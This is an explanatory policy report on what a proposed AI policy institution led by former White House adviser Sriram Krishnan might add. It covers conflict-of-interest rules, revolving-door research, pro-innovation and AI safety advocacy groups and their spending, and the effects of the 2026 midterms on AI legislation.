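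Krishnan's unofficial status also affects what he may do later. The Office of Government Ethics has advised that section 207 does not bar former employees from acting on matters they worked on only as independent contractors for their old agency. Informal advice presumably creates no new ban either, since contract work does not. Krishnan could help officials design a testing programme and later represent a company that wanted to join it, while a regular employee who had worked on that company's agreement could not represent the company in the same way.

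Officials would therefore have to protect themselves. They could ask Krishnan what his fund owns before seeking his advice, and keep a record of the conversation, but the conflict-of-interest laws don't require him to answer.

### Where other officials went

Sacks has come closest to keeping his influence while returning to business. A senator's letter on the Senate Banking Committee website cited press reports that he had taken a smaller, part-time White House role because he did not want to sell his stake in his firm, Craft Ventures. The website AI Directory reported that when he gave up the AI job in March 2026, he said he was no longer a special government employee.

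He then returned to venture capital and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Council members have usually been special government employees, so he may well hold that status again. The 130-day limit applies to any period of 365 days, so reaching it once does not rule out later service. As a federal advisory committee, the council generally has to meet in public and keep records that outsiders can request, duties that an individual outside adviser does not have. In his original announcement, quoted by NTD, Trump said that Krishnan would work with the council.

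Dean Ball joined OSTP in April 2025, helped write the AI Action Plan and left that August for the Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-innovation think tank. He also continued to write his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Section 207 hardly restricts this kind of work because Ball makes his arguments in public. The foundation already had donors, staff and a legal structure. Krishnan could also have joined an existing organisation and been publishing within weeks.

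Anthropic has hired at least two senior officials from the Biden administration. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the AI Safety Institute, which signed a testing agreement with the company in August 2024. She joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on socially beneficial uses of AI. As director, she very probably took a substantial part in that agreement, and if she did, she can never represent Anthropic to the government on it. She is still allowed to tell her colleagues how the institute's testers think. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, also joined in 2025 and became the company's head of national security policy.

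The same rules would apply to Thomas Lind, the cyber policy official. Axios reported in June that he planned to leave but did not name a new employer. If he joined an AI developer, the permanent ban would cover any agreement he had negotiated with a specific company, but not his knowledge of how officials judge whether a model is dangerous, which may be more valuable to an employer.

### Two institutions founded by former insiders

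Former officials have also founded new organisations. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created in 2018. Congress wrote several of the commission's recommendations into law before the commission closed in October 2021. That month Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that continued much of the commission's work on competition with China. He provided the initial money and hired the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, to run it.

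The project could start quickly because it inherited a research programme and people who already worked together. Krishnan has something like a programme in the AI Action Plan, but no comparable team has publicly followed him out of government. Schmidt's example also shows that someone can advise on an industry while investing in it. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission. Schmidt was wealthy enough not to need outside donors, but Krishnan has to raise money for his fund and would probably have to raise more for an institution.

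The America First Policy Institute is closer to Krishnan politically. Brooke Rollins and Larry Kudlow, who had advised Trump on domestic and economic policy, founded it in 2021 with Linda McMahon, a former head of the Small Business Administration. It planned to spend about $20 million in its first year. Officials from the first Trump administration worked there while they were out of power, and its staff reportedly drafted nearly 300 executive orders for a second term.

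After Trump won in 2024, he chose Rollins for agriculture secretary and McMahon for education secretary. Other members of the institute joined the government too, including Pam Bondi, who became attorney general, and Keith Kellogg, who appears on the White House staff list as special envoy for Ukraine and Russia. These appointments were probably the institute's greatest influence, though it is hard to measure because Trump already knew many of these people and might have appointed them anyway.

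Rollins and her colleagues had four years to prepare, and hundreds of former officials were looking for work. Krishnan, by contrast, left while his party still held the White House, so many of the people he might hire have government jobs. An institution founded now could be useful to the administration sooner, but the best time to recruit the administration's staff may be after January 2029.

### What are connections worth?

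*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists generated immediately fell by 24% on average and stayed lower. The senator's departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about policy, so the lost revenue is a reasonable estimate of what clients were paying for access to that senator.

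Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, found that politicians from both parties listened to a group of specialist lobbyists. But many lobbyists changed subjects when the politicians they knew moved to new committees, which suggests that clients valued the relationship more than expertise in any one field. Connections also brought a more consistent financial reward than expertise did.

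These results only partly apply to Krishnan, because they come from professional lobbyists and Congress. He worked in the executive branch and has not said he will lobby. Revenue also measures what clients were willing to pay, not whether they got the policy they wanted. For example, a company might hire a former official mainly to reassure its investors.

The hope of a later job can also affect what officials do while still in government. Shepherd and You (2020), in *Exit Strategy*, found that members of Congress gave lobbying firms more access when they employed staff who later became lobbyists. This is a correlation, and such staff may have preferred members who were already close to lobbyists. The question still arises for Krishnan, because three people told The Information that he had considered starting his own fund before he entered government. Nothing suggests that this affected his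 decisions there.

If Krishnan's contacts work like a lobbyist's, they will lose value as his friends leave government. Sacks has already given up the AI job, and by June influence had shifted to officials Krishnan had worked with less closely. The administration ends in January 2029, so investors who back Krishnan's fund for his access to this White House would have that access for less than a third of the fund's likely life.

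## How would it compare with existing pro-innovation AI groups?

The planned institution would join many existing groups with similar aims. Think tanks already design the kinds of policy Krishnan worked on, advertising groups promote them, and a super PAC has spent millions of dollars on candidates who support them. Most of these groups share his wish to build faster and his dislike of fifty sets of state rules. But some of his most likely allies oppose him on selling chips to China, and the November 2026 elections weakened the pro-innovation side as a whole.

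### Research and policy design

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is probably the think tank most like the one Krishnan reportedly had in mind. Technology workers on the political right founded it in 2014 as the Lincoln Network, to connect Silicon Valley with Washington, and changed its name about eight years later. Its stated purpose is to develop technology, talent and ideas for a freer and more abundant future. It has taken grants from the Hewlett and Knight foundations and from the philanthropic network of Charles Koch, the libertarian industrialist. Critics treat the Koch money as a sign that FAI exists to fight regulation, but Hewlett also funds groups that want more regulation.

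FAI already works on energy, the first item on Krishnan's list. According to a staff profile from the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), Pavan Venkatakrishnan, a former policy adviser there, helped save tax credits for "clean firm" energy before he joined FAI, while working at the Institute for Progress and a budget watchdog. Clean firm energy comes from low-carbon sources that run in any weather, such as nuclear and geothermal plants. Congress kept those tax credits in its July 2025 tax law while ending the ones for wind and solar much sooner. Because Venkatakrishnan worked on the law before joining FAI, the group probably deserves little recognition for that outcome.

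Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded the Institute for Progress (IFP) in 2022. It describes itself as a non-partisan think tank that aims to speed up scientific, technological and industrial progress while safeguarding humanity's future. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been one of its main backers and is also among the largest donors to AI safety research. This funding makes some of Krishnan's friends suspicious of IFP. Sacks has accused the same circle of donors of paying for a campaign to over-regulate AI.

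In its *Compute in America* series, which began in 2024, IFP argued that the government should open federal land to data centres and speed up their permits. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to find sites, and the AI Action Plan kept the idea. AI companies were asking for much the same thing, so nobody can say how much IFP's papers influenced the policy, but the papers gave officials a detailed proposal when they wanted one.

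The Abundance Institute, which launched in Utah in 2024, is the most committed of the three to preemption. It says it wants a political and cultural climate where new technologies can grow. Several of its staff came from a research centre at Utah State University that Koch's foundation helped fund, and critics see it as another branch of the same deregulatory network. Neil Chilson, its head of AI policy, argued in 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House passed the moratorium as part of the tax bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

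These organisations are small. Each probably spends well under $20 million a year, so Krishnan could afford to compete at that scale. Their influence depends on having a usable draft ready when a congressional office or an agency needs one.

### Advertising and elections

Leading the Future, the pro-innovation side's main super PAC, works with much larger sums. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, Krishnan's former bosses, have each given it $25 million; Andreessen had given half of his by the end of 2025. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna have together given at least $25 million.

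The network supports candidates of both parties. Zac Moffatt, one of its strategists, told Fox News that it backs "pro-innovation candidates who understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". In practice, it wants light federal rules that preempt state ones. In March 2026, it won all three Republican House primaries it had entered, spending at least $500,000 on each, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). All three seats were safely Republican, so the primaries practically decided who would go to Congress.

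Leading the Future, the industry's network, had its most expensive fight in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, was seeking the Democratic nomination for Congress. Stan reports that it spent more than $8.1 million against him, and that a rival network that favours stronger rules spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

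Build American AI is Leading the Future's non-profit arm. It began in late 2025 with a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI law, and presents itself as the voice of ordinary Americans who want the country to lead in AI. It claims more than 500,000 supporters, but Transformer, a news site about AI policy, found that it had spent at least $500,000 on advertisements to recruit them. Advocacy groups of every kind recruit supporters this way, but people who click on an advertisement may not care enough to call a senator. Trump signed his order against state AI laws within weeks of the group's launch, after months of lobbying by much larger interests. Congress has not passed the national law the group wants.

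The American Edge Project is older, formed in 2020 as a coalition to defend American technology companies against foreign rivals, above all Chinese ones, and to warn against regulation that would weaken them. Its first tax return showed one donation, $4 million from Facebook (now Meta), and critics have called the group a front for that company ever since. In 2022 it ran advertisements against antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology firms. Other opponents also spent heavily, and the main bill never reached a vote on the Senate floor. The group has since applied its argument about China to AI and warned against a patchwork of state AI laws.

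An institution staffed with engineers would have little reason to copy any of this. Krishnan's likely donors already pay for it and have begun to doubt that it works. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

### The groups that want stronger rules

Among AI safety advocates, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is the closest counterpart to the pro-innovation groups. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded it in 2023. It says it supports innovation but wants binding safeguards, and opponents accuse it of serving donors who exaggerate the dangers of AI. ARI has so far been on the winning side of the preemption debate, having lobbied against the moratorium that the Senate removed in 2025.

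Carson now also speaks for Public First, the network that spent $15 million on Bores. It is close to a mirror image of Leading the Future, with separate arms for Democrats and Republicans and a large AI company behind it. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the progressive Higher Ground Institute, puts the company's total at $40 million by November. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs.

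A newer set of groups, which Gage calls AI Populists, attacks the industry's power more than the technology. The two that spend on elections are Guardrails Alliance, which draws on teachers' unions and AI company employees, and Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Guardrails Alliance told reporters it wanted to make AI money "politically toxic".

The safety side, including these populists, outspent the pro-innovation side in federal races. Gage puts the totals at $44.4 million and $27.9 million, using Transformer's tracker of independent expenditures (money spent openly for or against a candidate). In June the gap was much smaller, at nearly $28 million to $22 million (Fortune, 2026). Stan cites a second tracker that puts the combined total at $79 million instead of $72.3 million.

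These figures are all incomplete. Leading the Future had raised over $100 million by June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and finished the cycle with just over $20 million. Even if all of the $27.9 million had been its own, more than $50 million would be unaccounted for. Some of the money presumably went on staff, advertisements that named no candidate, and Build American AI, and donors may not yet have paid all they promised.

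### Where the groups disagree

People and groups labelled "pro-innovation" disagree most sharply about selling chips to China. Krishnan defended limited sales, but IFP argued against selling advanced chips there in detailed studies published in 2025. Samuel Hammond, FAI's chief economist, has also criticised the sales. IFP and FAI are the think tanks whose work most resembles Krishnan's, but on this subject they are closer to ARI than to him.

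| | Preemption | Advanced chips for China | Testing of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan | For | For limited sales of older chips | Early government access, but no compulsory approval |
| FAI | Its best-known AI scholar wants it paired with federal transparency rules | Leading staff oppose sales | Favours a capable government testing body |
| IFP | Not one of its main causes | Against | Favours a capable government testing body |
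| Abundance Institute | Strongly for | Not one of its main causes | Sceptical of compulsory approval |
| Leading the Future and Build American AI | Strongly for | Not one of their main causes | Want light federal rules |
| ARI and Public First | Against, unless strong federal rules replace state ones | Against | Want binding safety rules |

Dean Ball, FAI's best-known AI scholar, proposed in 2025 overriding several kinds of state AI law for three years while requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans. His proposal would require more of companies than the White House's March 2026 proposals. Krishnan would face competition from a former colleague who knows the same officials and has already published a more detailed compromise.

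### How both sides fared in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, puts them ahead of Republicans by 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few races still undecided.

Leading the Future did poorly in competitive races. Stan reports that two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts two more defeats in competitive races, for House seats in Montana and North Carolina. Shakeel Hashim's analysis for Transformer, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), treats South Carolina as the only competitive race the network entered. Gage and Hashim evidently define "competitive" differently.

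The network had largely avoided such races. Sledge found that by late October AI super PACs on both sides had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". A high win rate in safe seats proves little. White (2026) makes this point in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* about the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs used the same method. She puts the two industries' combined spending at $250 million and finds that most of what they spent on close races backed losing candidates.

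The safety groups claimed a triumph, and Hashim agrees that their super PACs "won big". But Gage reports that while Public First's Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost. All 11 of the populist groups' targets lost, but ten were apparently Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. As Gage says, it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the Democratic wave.

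A House race in Florida suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. That result fits a national swing to the Democrats, but it would be hard to reconcile with the results in South Carolina and Montana if voters had been choosing between the two networks' views of AI.

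Voters expressed their views on data centres more clearly, going against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost half of them in Ohio. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors the next morning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim nevertheless thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races. The poll may not contradict him, because people readily agree that an issue matters to them when a pollster names it, even if it doesn't change which party they vote for.

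The winners believe the issue helped them. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects passages from their victory speeches, including "I do not work for data centers" from Sherrod Brown in Ohio.

### A Democratic Congress and a founder from Trump's White House

The election results damage the pro-innovation groups' shared cause. The day after the vote, Rijo (2026) observed in *Democrats win Congress* that a Democratic Congress upends Republican plans to override state AI laws. Hashim goes further and expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 with tough safety standards, compulsory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption than House negotiators proposed in June. That timetable looks optimistic, since Congress has never passed a general AI safety law. His outlet's publisher also receives money from donors who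 care about AI safety, but the direction he describes is hard to dispute.

Democrats still can't legislate alone. With 55 senators, they would need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that Trump also keeps his veto. If everyone voted, overriding it would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 12 Republicans in the Senate and about 34 in the House. Most AI laws before 2029 will therefore need Trump's agreement.

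Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that the party had lost ground on AI safety and could win the issue by 2028 if it wrote Trump's AI accord into law. Parts of the industry are also moving toward safety rules. The Chamber of Progress, a coalition with technology companies among its backers, asked the new Congress for AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). An institution that only repeated the arguments of 2025 would soon have fewer allies than Krishnan had in office.

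It would also attract investigators. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how the Commerce Department approved chip sales to China, and whether political or industry pressure influenced the approvals. It also expects questions about the department's model-testing body, which the government has again renamed, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The press has linked Krishnan to both subjects, so committees could reasonably ask him to testify.

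A new non-profit would add to that exposure. Congress will probably shift its attention from left-leaning foundations to organisations with ties to the administration, according to WilmerHale's *2026 US Midterm Elections and the Impact on Philanthropy and Nonprofits* (2026). In September four Democratic senators wrote to Freedom 250, the body Trump set up for the country's 250th anniversary, asking it to disclose its donations and questioning whether companies were giving money to get better treatment from the government. A policy group whose founder regularly talks to White House officials would invite the same question, and from January Democrats will control the committees that can issue subpoenas. Those committees could subpoena donors' names even if the group's legal form kept them out of public filings.

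WilmerHale also expects both parties to remain interested in non-profits' foreign funding and their dealings with China. Krishnan would be unwise to accept Gulf money for an institution that promoted American AI exports, even if the law allowed it.

Opposition from Congress might help Krishnan raise money from some donors. The America First Policy Institute raised money and recruited staff while its side was out of power, and conservatives who fear strict AI laws may now want to fund another organisation to resist them. But they could instead give to Leading the Future, which still has $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

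### What could a new institution add?

Krishnan's White House experience is valuable, but Ball has it too. His continuing contact with the administration is rarer. If Democrats write the next AI law and Trump has to sign it, both sides will need people who know what the other can accept. Krishnan has close friends on Trump's side but would still have to earn Democrats' trust. He could start by publishing a proposal that gave them something he has opposed, such as compulsory testing for a few of the most capable models. Without such a concession, Democratic staff would probably prefer to talk to FAI or the companies.

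Krishnan could use his ties to engineers to fill a clearer gap. The existing think tanks employ some technically trained people, but they mostly write papers and draft laws. A team that built working tools, for electricity forecasts or hospital trials of AI, would give officials something they can't easily get from a policy paper. Recruitment would be hard, because AI companies pay far more than non-profits. Krishnan might persuade experienced engineers to come for a year or two, as some already do in government.

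Diplomacy is the least crowded area. The pro-innovation groups concentrate on Congress, federal agencies and the states, while Krishnan has dealt with officials in the Gulf, Britain and India. Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project already studies technological competition among allies, but few outsiders check whether the big technology agreements that governments announce lead to working data centres, or whether buyers of the American AI stack get the reliable access they were promised. Krishnan knows the people who could answer those questions. He also helped promote some of the deals, and his fund might invest in companies that profit from them, so other researchers would need to see his evidence before relying on his findings.

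A new body would mostly duplicate the work others have been doing for years on preemption, permits and energy. Krishnan could get much of what he wants sooner and more cheaply by starting a small programme on engineering and foreign policy inside an existing think tank. FAI would be the obvious host, if he and its staff could work together despite disagreeing over chips.
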